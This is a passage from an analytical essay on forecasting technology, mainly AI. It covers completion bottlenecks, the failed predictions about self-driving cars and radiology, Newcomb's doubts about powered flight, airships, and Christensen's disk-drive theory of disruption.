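With two components at 20%, success starts at about 3%. Fixing one of them raises it to 13%, and fixing the other then raises it to 60%. So progress on one bottleneck can go almost unnoticed while another remains. A score like RLI's, which counts only complete successes, can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. The pattern of RLI scores fits this explanation, but it is unproven because nobody has broken the projects into components.

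Partial scores support the idea. The median task in OSWorld 2.0, the newer test of computer use, takes a person 1.6 hours. Clark, in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best system in mid-2026 earned 54.8% of the available partial credit but completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

The example makes bottlenecks look worse than they are in one respect, because it assumes that nobody can step in. If a person takes over the tenth component and always gets it right, the AI's other nine all succeed 63% of the time, with no improvement in the AI. A system may therefore be very useful to a designer long before it can replace one.

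### Reverse salients and the slide presentation

The historian Thomas Hughes studied how electrical power systems grew and noticed that a single technical or social problem often stalled progress. He called such a problem a reverse salient. A salient is a part of a military front line that juts forward, so a reverse salient is a part that has fallen behind. Because it holds back the rest of the system, it attracts engineers and money.

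Edison's early direct-current system, for example, could not carry power economically much more than a mile from the generator. Engineers never really solved this problem within the low-voltage system. They got round it with alternating current, which transformers can step up for long distances and down again for homes. In the terms used here, the short range was a limit of low-voltage direct current but only a lag for electric power as a whole. A forecaster in the 1880s could have understood the engineering and still wrongly concluded that electricity would never reach the countryside.

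*The Shape of AI*, an essay in Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, applies the idea to slide presentations. Models could already read a book, choose the main points and arrange them, which Mollick considers the intellectually demanding part. But they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Google's image model Nano Banana Pro, released in November 2025, could draw legible text and clean layouts. Google's NotebookLM then began to produce each slide as a single image, in any style Mollick asked for, including 1980s punk. Models had been able to summarise for over a year, and better images suddenly made that ability useful.

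Mollick's evidence is his own trial of a few products, and he doesn't count how many decks a client would accept. He also mentions that a slide generated as a picture can't be edited. GPT-5.5's bathroom had a worse version of this problem, because the client had asked for a model and got a picture of one. Better image generation removed the bottleneck for people who only need to look at the result, but not for those who need to change it or build something from it.

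Mollick advises people to watch the bottlenecks instead of the benchmarks. This is sensible if they can tell which weakness is the bottleneck, but that is often clear only afterwards. Many people could have named image quality as a problem in 2024. To predict that fixing it would immediately improve slides, but improve architecture much less, they would have needed a fairly exact idea of what each job involves.

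### Whether growth will overtake unevenness

Mollick wrote partly in reply to the writer Tomas Pueyo, who had posted on X a widely shared drawing of AI's future. Pueyo accepts that AI is uneven and may stay so, but he expects it eventually to be better than people even at the things it does worst, because he thinks human ability is more or less fixed while AI's keeps growing. In his view, once that happens, it won't matter that AI is worse at running a vending machine than at mathematics.

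Mollick thinks the gaps could last. His main example is long-term memory, where the tests he cites found very little improvement. Pueyo's argument works only if the weakest abilities grow too, because an ability that stays at zero will never overtake anyone, however fast the others improve. But scores that have barely moved are poor evidence that they never will. The 2.5% score, for example, rose after people quoted it.

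Some of Mollick's other bottlenecks have nothing to do with ability. An AI that found drug candidates ten times faster would still have to wait for patients to go through clinical trials and for officials to review the results. In another example, researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce 12 medical reviews in two days, work that would normally take about 12 person-years. The system couldn't email the original researchers for unpublished data, which caused less than 1% of the errors but meant that a person still had to be involved. Even if Pueyo is right that AI will surpass people at every task, Mollick could be right that people will still be needed, at least until institutions change or AI systems are given access to email.

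Clark's view is closer to Pueyo's. He expects people to find new tasks that AI can't do, but doubts that they will find them as fast as AI learns the old ones. The RLI scores since he wrote that in the summer give his view some support. But RLI leaves out teamwork and any project that involves talking to the client, so a system could score 100% without ever having tried either. Mollick expects people to keep their advantage in those parts of a designer's or consultant's job, such as winning agreement from everyone involved and working out what a client needs but hasn't said.

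## Driving and radiology: early successes read too widely

Forecasters often have to judge a job's future from a machine's success at one part of it. In the 2010s, machines succeeded at parts of driving and radiology, and many forecasters expected them to do the rest soon. Enough time has passed to compare those forecasts with what happened.

### From desert races to public roads

In March 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entry travelled just over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course of 132 miles, and Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours. DARPA held its next race in November 2007 on the streets of a disused air force base, where the cars had to obey traffic rules among human drivers. Six of the 11 finalists completed it.

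The races overturned at least one pessimistic view. In a 2004 book, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that is very hard to reduce to rules, and three years later the cars were making such turns. But the races left out much of what makes driving difficult. The 2005 teams received their route as a list of map coordinates two hours before the start. The 2007 course had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and the winner averaged about 14 miles an hour.

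Google began its own project in 2009 with several engineers from the races. Its founders chose ten routes of 100 miles each in California, and by the end of 2010 a car had driven every one without a person taking over. Confident forecasts followed:

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | September 2012 | ordinary people can use self-driving cars within five years | public driverless rides began in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
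| Chris Urmson, head of Google's project | March 2015 | his 11-year-old son will not need a driving licence in four and a half years | in late 2019 almost everyone still needed one |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | December 2015 | complete autonomy in about two years | in late 2017 Teslas still needed a driver watching the road |
| Mark Fields, Ford | August 2016 | cars without steering wheels in volume by 2021, for ride services | Argo AI, the company Ford backed to build the system, closed in 2022 |
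| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | in 2021 nearly all had human drivers |

Urmson said his team's goal was that his son wouldn't need a driving licence, so his forecast is less firm than the others. All five had a product or a company to promote.

### Why thousands of good miles prove little

In his 2015 talk, Urmson described one of Google's cars meeting a woman in an electric wheelchair who was chasing a duck round the road with a broom. The car slowed down and handled the situation, but nobody could have listed that scene in advance.

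In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside marked crossings. The safety driver, whose job was to step in, had been looking at a phone.

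Suppose that a car fails at random, on average once every m miles. The chance that it drives n miles without a failure is

P(no failure) = e^(−n/m)

| Miles driven | Fails once in 10,000 miles | Once in 100,000 | Once in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0% | 0.005% | 37% |
| 3,000,000 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 5% |

After a car drives 5,000 miles without a failure, an observer can more or less rule out that it fails every 1,000 miles on average. But a car that fails once in 100,000 miles would very probably have the same record, as would one that fails once in a million. If the observer had thought those two rates equally likely, then by Bayes' rule the record would raise their belief in the lower one from 50% to only 51%. It takes about three million miles without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that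 a car fails less than once per million miles.

Google's ten routes were even weaker evidence. A car that fails on average once every 100 miles has a 37% chance of completing a given 100-mile route, and the team could try again after a failed run.

Deaths are much rarer than one per million miles. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

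Developers also have to fix the failures they find. In an invented example, 1,000 kinds of odd situation defeat a car, and each comes up once in 10 million miles, so together they cause a failure every 10,000 miles. A test of 100,000 miles would turn up about ten of them, and fixing those ten would cut the failure rate by only 1%. The car would have to drive almost seven million miles to meet half the kinds at least once. Progress is much faster if the system generalises well, so that a fix for one situation also helps with others. The example shows how a car can learn ordinary driving in a year or two and then improve very slowly, as METR's figures for Tesla suggest.

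### Cruise stops and Waymo grows

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors (GM), was running driverless taxis in San Francisco by 2022. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's permits three weeks later, partly because regulators said Cruise had withheld footage of the dragging. GM stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, and cited the time and money needed to expand as well as growing competition.

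So a rare situation exposed something the car couldn't do, but the company's conduct and its owner's patience also helped decide the outcome. The main competitor was Waymo, which grew out of Google's project. In May 2023, Waymo was giving about 10,000 rides a week across all its cities. By September 2026, it was giving about 357,000 a week in California alone (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its weekly rides therefore doubled at least every eight months on average.

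Waymo says little about the size of its fleet. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, cites Bloomberg estimates totaling at least 3,600 cars, about a third of them in and around San Francisco. Herger counts 13 metropolitan areas with commercial service, while Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14 cities. In late October the company was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas, according to Lambert (2026), *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

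Waymo opens each city in stages. In Dallas, it started with people from a waiting list in February 2026 and opened to everyone in August. At that point, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), it was still testing at one of the city's airports and had not begun driverless tests on the freeways.

The best safety evidence is about injuries. In 2025 Waymo's own researchers, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Using the same cities matters because a company that chose easy roads would look good against a national average. The distance was too short to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have about an even chance of covering 56.7 million miles without a death.

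The forecasters of 2012 to 2016 got the date wrong because they overestimated the cars' ability. No car of the time could handle rare situations well enough to drive without supervision. Waymo's cars now drive unsupervised in some cities, so in those cities, at least, the earlier failures only delayed driverless cars.

Waymo also overestimated how soon its cars would be widely used. In 2018, it said its new cars could be making a million trips a day in 2020. By September 2026 the cars could clearly do the driving, but they made only about 51,000 trips a day in California. A driverless taxi service still needs vehicles, depots, permits and enough customers in the right places, and Hubbard finds that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles in the state without a passenger.

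### Advice to stop training radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down yet. He thought it completely obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*).

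Neural networks had just become very good at sorting photographs into categories, such as telling a dog from a sailboat. The radiologist John Mongan, quoted in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, says the people making such predictions understood computer vision but not radiology.

Medical results soon seemed to support Hinton. In 2017 a Stanford team released CheXNet, which was trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays and beat a panel of radiologists at detecting pneumonia. But like most such programs since, CheXNet was a classifier, which can only detect the conditions on its list. The researcher Deena Mousa explains in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress, 2025) that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of programs to cover even a modest part of a day's work. About 60% of the programs cover stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for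 only a minority of scans.

Accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a program moves to a new hospital. Among programs cleared in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found one cause of the drop in accuracy. Their networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, and pneumonia was about 30 times as common in the images from one hospital as in those from another. A network could therefore improve its test score by recognising the hospital, and that part of the score would not reflect any ability to help a doctor.

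Developers also tend to train on clear images with an agreed diagnosis, which are the cases doctors already find easiest. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding because of the bright streaks they make.

Hinton could have found a warning in the history of breast screening. In 1998, American regulators approved software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. It had done well in trials, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. A study of 43 clinics found that the seven that adopted it did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancers. In a 2004 experiment, specialists using the software spotted about half of the cancers, while a group reading the same films without it spotted 68%. Many of those using the software seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that the film showed no cancer.

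### The rest of the job, and the demand for it

Radiologists also advise other doctors, supervise scans, teach and talk to patients. A Works in Progress article cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. A reader objected in a comment that the rest included meals, teaching and hands-on procedures that many radiologists never do, so a typical radiologist may well spend most of the day on images.

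The disagreement matters for employment. Suppose that reading images takes a share s of the work, that AI takes over all of it, and that the other work grows in step with the number of scans. To keep the same number of radiologists busy, the number of scans has to grow by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

With s at 36%, a 56% increase in scans is enough. With s at 60%, the number of scans has to reach two and a half times its original level. Increases of the smaller size have happened. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists at one Canadian hospital became 27% more productive with plain X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. No radiologists lost their jobs, and imaging per insured American patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

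American radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 positions in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts average pay at $571,000 for 2025, up 9%, and says the number of active radiologists grew by about 10% over ten years. In May 2026, 7,469 job postings were open. Lohr (2025) reports in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group that uses more than 250 AI models, had increased its number of radiologists by 55% since Hinton's advice, to more than 400.

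These figures refute the advice, but they don't show that AI had no effect on demand for radiologists. Americans have grown older and more of them have insurance, so demand might have risen even faster without AI. Some of the evidence people cite is about a different job. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, points to a shortage of about 600 radiologic technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technologists take the images, but Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who read them.

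Payment and insurance rules also kept radiologists employed, and these rules would have applied even to a perfect program. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance schemes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that software makes alone, since one fault could harm thousands of patients.

### Hinton's account and what AI now reads alone

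In 2025 Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together.

Here he concedes that he was wrong to infer use from ability, since a forecast about image analysis is no reason to stop training people for the whole job. He was also wrong about image analysis itself, at least about the five-year date. Radiology's Last Exam, a test of difficult cases from Ashoka University in India, gives an idea of how late general-purpose models were to gain this ability. In September 2025 radiologists diagnosed 83% of its cases correctly and the best model about 30%. Two months later *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported that a new Google model had diagnosed a little over half correctly, ahead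 of trainee doctors at 45%.

By mid-2026 the best models nearly matched radiologists' accuracy on a second, 200-case version of the test. But this version also scores confidence. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists got 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points and the best model, Claude Fable 5, got 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Several models would have scored much better if they had guessed less. Hinton's outer limit of ten years was nearly right for raw accuracy on these cases, but the models still aren't reliable enough at identifying cases to leave to a doctor.

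Some specialised programs now work without a doctor. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that in September 2026 the Berlin company Vara got European certification to close breast-screening cases without a radiologist. Screening programmes in Europe have two people read every mammogram, though about 97% turn out normal. Vara's software can report the clearly normal ones by itself, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. A Lithuanian company, Oxipit, received a similar certificate for normal chest X-rays in 2022.

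Vara says this took ten years, and the difficulty of measuring rare failures helps explain why. Screening finds cancer in roughly six women in a thousand, so a program that called every mammogram normal would be right 99.4% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a program misses at most one cancer in every 10,000 mammograms it clears, a company would need about 30,000 cleared mammograms without a miss. It can also take years to discover that a cancer was missed.

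The new-hospital problem also needs continuing work. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, Vara sets the software's threshold separately for each site and watches for changes in the scanning equipment.

American regulators are moving more slowly. In June 2026 they gave "breakthrough" status to a program that drafts chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The status speeds up a review but doesn't permit sale. If AI starts to take work from radiologists, their pay may change before their employment does. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026), the breast radiologist Wendie Berg suggests that autonomous AI may shift pay in her field dramatically,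 because pay there now depends mainly on how much work each doctor does.

### Whether these cases discredit today's forecasts

People often cite Hinton's forecast and the self-driving forecasts as reasons to doubt what AI researchers predict now. The Decoder concludes that AI specialists "routinely overestimate how fast entire professions can be replaced", but two cases can't show a routine, especially when they are famous because the forecasts failed. Levy and Murnane's left-turn example and Vitor's side of the bet about the fox and the raven underestimated what AI could do, and both are quoted much less often. A fair test would collect forecasts before their outcomes were known.

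Driving and radiology are better evidence against inferring, from success at part of a job, that the occupation will end by a certain date. In both fields, forecasters had seen good results on typical cases but knew little about rare ones. They also treated the remaining tasks as details, though one of those tasks could hold up the whole job. Anyone who makes the same inference today, for example by predicting the end of lawyers from a high score on a law exam, also needs evidence about rare cases and the remaining tasks.

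Radiology is a weak guide to less protected occupations such as advertising, where no insurer has to approve the work and clients can buy it from anyone. Driving has rules too, but the self-driving cars of 2016 would have failed even without them, so regulation is a less convincing explanation in that case.

A common reply is that today's models are general, while CheXNet and its successors were narrow. This is partly right. Each classifier needed its own labelled images and its own approval, and none could write to a surgeon or read a patient's history. A general-purpose model can attempt all of these tasks, and an improvement made for one purpose may carry over to others. On the second version of Radiology's Last Exam, the leading general-purpose models did much better than models trained specially for medicine. Radiology products are also becoming more general. *Foundation Model-Based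 Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes one of the first cleared chest X-ray programs built on a broadly trained model. The program looks for several kinds of abnormality at once.

General models address the objection that AI can do only one of a radiologist's tasks. But their rare failures are no easier to measure, and a model that can attempt any task has more ways to fail than one that looks only for pneumonia. Generality also doesn't determine who is liable for a wrong diagnosis. The argument from generality is therefore strongest for work that someone can easily check before using, such as a mathematical proof, and weakest for unsupervised work where one mistake can kill.

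A forecast about a whole industry should also be discounted more than one about a first working service. Brin said five years, and driverless rides opened to the public in one area after eight, so doubling his figure would have been slightly too cautious. Doubling Zimmer's five years gives September 2026, and human drivers still gave most of Lyft's rides.

Doubt can also go too far. In late 2023, Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in San Francisco, although Cruise's cars were off the road and companies had been missing their target dates for a decade. Someone who looked only at those failures could have concluded that driverless taxis would never work at scale.

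## Flight and disk drives: early weaknesses read as limits

Aeroplanes are the best-known case of too much doubt about a technology. Simon Newcomb, one of the most famous American astronomers of his day, argued in several magazine articles between 1901 and 1903 that nobody could build a useful flying machine from known materials. Much of his physics was right, though people now quote him mostly as a joke.

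### Newcomb's cube and square

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), Newcomb imagines two flying machines of the same design, one twice as large as the other in every dimension. The larger one has 2³ = 8 times the weight but only 2² = 4 times the wing area, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice as much. Its engine has less than eight times the power, so the engine doesn't make up the difference. The smallest machines should therefore fly most easily. Newcomb expects that a watchmaker will build the first successful one and that it will carry nothing heavier than an insect.

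In October 1903 Newcomb repeated the argument and added an objection about landing. Only speed holds an aeroplane up, so he did not see how a pilot could stop without falling. He reprinted this version in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (Newcomb, 1906). He thought he had shown, as completely as anyone can show a physical fact, that no combination of known substances, machines and forces would carry people long distances through the air. That would take a discovery, such as a substance a hundred times as strong as steel or a way to reverse gravity, which he didn't rule out. Today in Science History quotes the 1903 article as saying that the twentieth century would "quite likely" see natural forces that made flight between continents possible, but the reprint says only that this is "not impossible".

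### Langley's failures and the Wrights' flights

One of Newcomb's predictions was already wrong when he made it. In May 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown an unmanned steam-powered model weighing about 25 pounds for more than half a mile over the Potomac River.

Langley then scaled his design up about fourfold to carry a pilot. On 7 October 1903 a catapult threw the machine off the roof of a houseboat, and it fell straight into the river. On 8 December he tried again, and the rear wings and tail collapsed during the launch. The pilot, Charles Manly, survived both attempts.

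Two days after the first attempt, a New York Times editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, called it a "ridiculous fiasco" and suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might need one to ten million years to build a machine that really flew.

Orville and Wilbur Wright flew ten weeks later, on 17 December, near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. Their first flight lasted 12 seconds and covered 120 feet, and the fourth and longest lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet. These flights didn't refute Newcomb's claim, which was about long distances. But in October 1905 Wilbur flew 24 miles in 39 minutes, and at the end of 1908 he stayed up for more than two hours. The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) reports that Newcomb was still sceptical that September. He died in July 1909, two weeks before Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel.

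### The premise that failed

The cube and the square are correct, but the lift from a wing depends on speed as well as area. At a given angle and in air of a given density,

lift = constant × wing area × speed²

A machine twice as large therefore needs twice the lift from each square foot, which it gets by flying √2 times as fast, or about 41% faster. Newcomb knew this, and explained in the same article that an aeroplane can bear any weight if it goes fast enough. His scaling argument shows that larger machines need more speed and somewhat more power per pound, which makes size a problem for engine builders.

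The Wrights' machine weighed about 745 pounds with its pilot and had 510 square feet of wing, so each square foot carried about 1.5 pounds. It flew at an airspeed of roughly 45 feet per second. A fully loaded Boeing 747-400 carries about 155 pounds per square foot, around a hundred times as much. Other things equal, lift per square foot is proportional to air density times the square of airspeed. The 747 cruises about 18 times as fast in air less than a third as dense, which accounts for the difference, since 18² × 0.31 is about a hundred.

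Builders could also change the design. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a machine need not be an enlarged copy of a smaller one. Newcomb agreed and limited his law to machines "on the same model throughout", though his conclusion covered every machine anyone could build. The Wrights stacked two wings, which gave them a large wing area without one enormous wing. Like the perceptron theorem, Newcomb's proof held for one class of designs, and builders could use others.

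The objection about landing was out of date too. Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides in Germany in the 1890s and landed nearly all of them safely, though a crash killed him in 1896. The Wrights made between 700 and 1,000 glides in 1902 alone. A glider pilot gains speed while descending, then raises the nose just before touching the ground.

Newcomb also expected materials and power to be the obstacle. Yet Langley's machine was about as heavy as the Wrights' and had 52 horsepower to their 12. Unlike Langley, the Wrights had a good method of control, in which the pilot twisted the wings to keep the machine level, and a lot of practice with it. Newcomb's law may fit Langley better than the Wrights, since enlarging a design without rethinking it weakens it. Langley blamed the launching gear, but later engineers have often blamed the frame.

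Octave Chanute, an engineer who had advised the Wrights, made the scaling argument even after the first flights. He surveyed the field for The Popular Science Monthly (1904) and thought flying machines would be fast and good for sport but too small to be commercial carriers, because weight grows with the cube of a machine's length and wing area only with the square. He knew that the machines worked and that higher speeds would help, but he still treated the small loads of 1904 as a lasting limit.

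### The airship, which started ahead

Newcomb's preferred vehicle was the airship, which floats because it is filled with a light gas. When an airship doubles in every dimension, its weight and lift grow eightfold but air resistance at a given speed grows only fourfold, so large airships are more efficient. He proposed one at least 200 feet in diameter and 800 feet long, which he thought could be much faster than an ocean liner.

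For decades, airships looked more promising than aeroplanes for long flights. *The Aerial Battleship* (Dienstbach and MacMechen, 1909) describes a German Zeppelin that had just flown 850 miles in 36 hours without landing. Blériot's Channel flight that summer covered about 23 miles. In 1929 the Graf Zeppelin flew round the world with passengers, and in 1936 the Hindenburg carried about 50 at a time across the Atlantic. Regular transatlantic passenger service by aeroplane did not begin until 1939.

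By then the large passenger airship was finished. The British R101 crashed in bad weather in 1930, killing 48 people. Storms destroyed two American naval airships, the Akron in 1933, killing 73, and the Macon in 1935. The Hindenburg fire killed 36 in 1937. The Hindenburg had cruised at about 75 miles an hour, less than half the speed of airliners at the time.

Some of these weaknesses were fixable. For example, both American ships used helium, which doesn't burn. But the size of an airship depends on the density of air, which no engineer can change. A cubic metre of hydrogen lifts about 1.1 kilograms, and even a cubic metre of vacuum would lift only 1.2, so an airship has to be enormous for its load. Doubling its speed takes about eight times the power, and a structure that is both huge and light is hard to protect from storms. *The Airship*, an early newspaper column, predicted that a few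 hours of gale would beat a dirigible to pieces, which was a better forecast on this point than the astronomer's.

In 1909, asking what each aircraft's weaknesses depended on would have been more useful than comparing range and load, which favoured the airship. The aeroplane's short range depended on engines and structures that were improving every year, while the airship's bulk depended on the density of air, which was fixed. This is much easier to see afterwards. Newcomb was also trying to separate what engineers could change from what they couldn't, and he wrongly placed the aeroplane's limits among the things they couldn't.

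### Small disk drives that were worse

Figures from the disk drive industry show how long a weakness can take to stop mattering. A disk drive stores a computer's data on spinning magnetic disks, and manufacturers classify drives by disk diameter. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen used a database of every model introduced between 1975 and 1994 to study why leading manufacturers kept losing their position when a smaller size came along.

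He compares typical drives of two sizes in 1981, when the smaller one had been on sale for less than a year:

| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (megabytes) | 60 | 10 |
| Time to reach data (milliseconds) | 30 | 160 |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Price of the drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Volume (cubic inches) | 566 | 150 |
| Weight (pounds) | 21 | 6 |

The makers of minicomputers, which were about the size of a desk, cared about the measures in the first three rows, and by those the small drive was far from adequate. The makers of desktop computers bought it because they needed a light drive that fitted inside the case and cost less in total. Christensen uses the term "disruptive technology" for a product that is worse by the established measures but has other qualities that a new group of customers wants. Sales to those customers then pay for its improvement.

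### When worse becomes good enough

Christensen's main tool is a chart with two kinds of line. One kind shows the average capacity of new drives of each size, and the other shows the capacity that came with a typical computer of each type, which he treats as demand. Capacity grew faster than demand in all three of these markets:

| Drive and its first market | Growth in capacity per year | Growth in demand per year |
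|---|---|---|
| 14-inch, mainframes | 22% | 15% |
| 8-inch, minicomputers | over 40% | 25% |
| 5.25-inch, desktop computers | about 50% | 25% |

A small drive becomes good enough for a larger computer when its line on the chart crosses the line for demand in that computer, even if it doesn't match the best large drive. The target here is what customers need, which changes over time, whereas METR's estimate of how long computer use would take to reach the level of software work used a fixed level of ability as its target.

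If a drive has capacity S, customers want D, and the two grow at yearly rates g and d, the time until they meet is

t = ln(D / S) / ln((1 + g) / (1 + d))

In early 1985 Seagate, the leading maker of 5.25-inch drives, showed its customers a working 3.5-inch prototype. It held 20 megabytes, but the customers wanted 40 to 60 for their next computers. At the 5.25-inch drive's growth rates, a twofold gap would close in ln 2 / ln 1.2 ≈ 3.8 years, or by late 1988. Christensen's chart also shows the lines crossing in 1988.

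The formula is less accurate for the 8-inch drive. In 1980 the largest held 40 megabytes, while mainframe makers wanted at least 300. With capacity growing 40% a year and demand growing 15%, the drives would have met that demand after about ten years. But Christensen reports that they were replacing 14-inch drives in the cheaper mainframes by the mid-1980s. Customers with modest needs switch first, so a calculation based on the typical customer puts the start of the change too late. The growth rates are also averages over whole periods, which nobody could have known at the beginning.

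Seagate's customers were right that its prototype 3.5-inch drive was no use to them in 1985, and the company cancelled the project. By the time Seagate started selling 3.5-inch drives in 1988, the industry had shipped nearly $750 million worth, many for portable computers.

### The critics

In *The Disruption Machine*, published in The New Yorker, the historian Jill Lepore (2014) argues that Christensen chose cases to suit his theory of disruption and stopped following them at convenient moments. Seagate, his leading example of a company that missed a disruption, was the largest company in the disk-drive industry when his book came out. Lepore also finds the theory circular, because an established company's failure counts as proof that it didn't disrupt (quoted in Longreads' *Jill Lepore's critical look at the language of innovation in tech*).

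Lepore's point about Seagate weakens a claim about companies more than it weakens the claim about technology discussed here. The 3.5-inch drive went from inadequate to standard, regardless of which companies sold it. EdSurge (2014) quotes the journalist Will Oremus, who thought Lepore's hand-picked counterexamples were no more conclusive than Christensen's hand-picked examples.

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh did something more systematic for MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015). They took all 77 cases from two of Christensen's books and asked about 80 experts whether each case had four features that the theory requires. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) lists the counts:

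| Feature | Cases out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Established companies were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The products came to exceed what customers needed | 17 |
| The companies could have responded but didn't | 47 |
| The companies got into trouble as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

Seven cases is 9%. If the four features were independent, about four cases would have all of them by chance, so seven is weak evidence that they form a single pattern. But requiring all four is strict, and most cases had only one or two judges.

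The low count in the second row matters most for forecasting. Disk drive capacity grew faster than demand, but customers often find uses for whatever they get. When local computer networks became faster, people sent more data over them. Where needs grow as fast as the leading product improves, an inferior product has to meet a standard that rises faster, and it may never become good enough.

Christensen was furious with Lepore and called her article "a criminal act of dishonesty", according to Business Insider's *Clayton Christensen*. He also conceded that a professor at Dartmouth's business school had shown he was wrong about the causal mechanism, but said that such corrections improve a theory rather than discredit it. Years earlier, he had answered the complaint that statistical tests failed to support him by saying that their measures were too blunt and that detailed cases were the right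 test. King and Baatartogtokh's study was partly a response to that argument. King adds in an article for EIX that Christensen later called the iPhone disruptive after all, but to personal computers rather than other phones. A theory that can be revised this way after the fact is not much help in making predictions.

Christensen made one clear forecast about drives. In the 1990s he and Joseph Bower warned that established companies were ignoring the 1.8-inch drive just as they had ignored earlier small sizes. When a marketing executive at the drive manufacturer Conner Peripherals publicly disagreed, they told him he was making exactly the mistake they had described. The executive was right, because although the 1.8-inch drive later sold well in Apple's iPod, it never displaced the larger sizes, and manufacturers have stopped making it.

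### Why such stories can't give a rate

The success of aeroplanes and small disk drives doesn't show that early weaknesses usually go away. That inference suffers from survivorship bias, the error of generalising from the cases that lasted when the ones that didn't have dropped out of view. Most people know that early aeroplanes could barely fly, because aeroplanes succeeded. Few can name a technology that was weak in 1903 and stayed weak, since nobody had much reason to write its history.

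Suppose, to use invented figures, that 1,000 new technologies each have a serious weakness and 200 of them overcome it. If writers tell the story of half the successes but only one in a hundred of the failures, readers will hear of 100 weaknesses that were overcome and 8 that lasted. The success rate will look like 93% when it is really 20%. If 800 of the technologies had overcome their weakness instead, the rate in the stories would be 99.5%. Readers would hardly notice the difference between 93% and 99.5%, so the stories are nearly useless for judging whether most weaknesses last.

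Forecasts are also remembered selectively. Newcomb is famous because he was wrong, and few people remember the pessimists who were right. He gave an example of such pessimists himself in 1901. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite, and enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who correctly called the idea absurd. Newcomb warned his readers against the argument that because "we have seen many wonders", nothing is impossible, which was good advice even though he gave it in an article about why people wouldn't fly.

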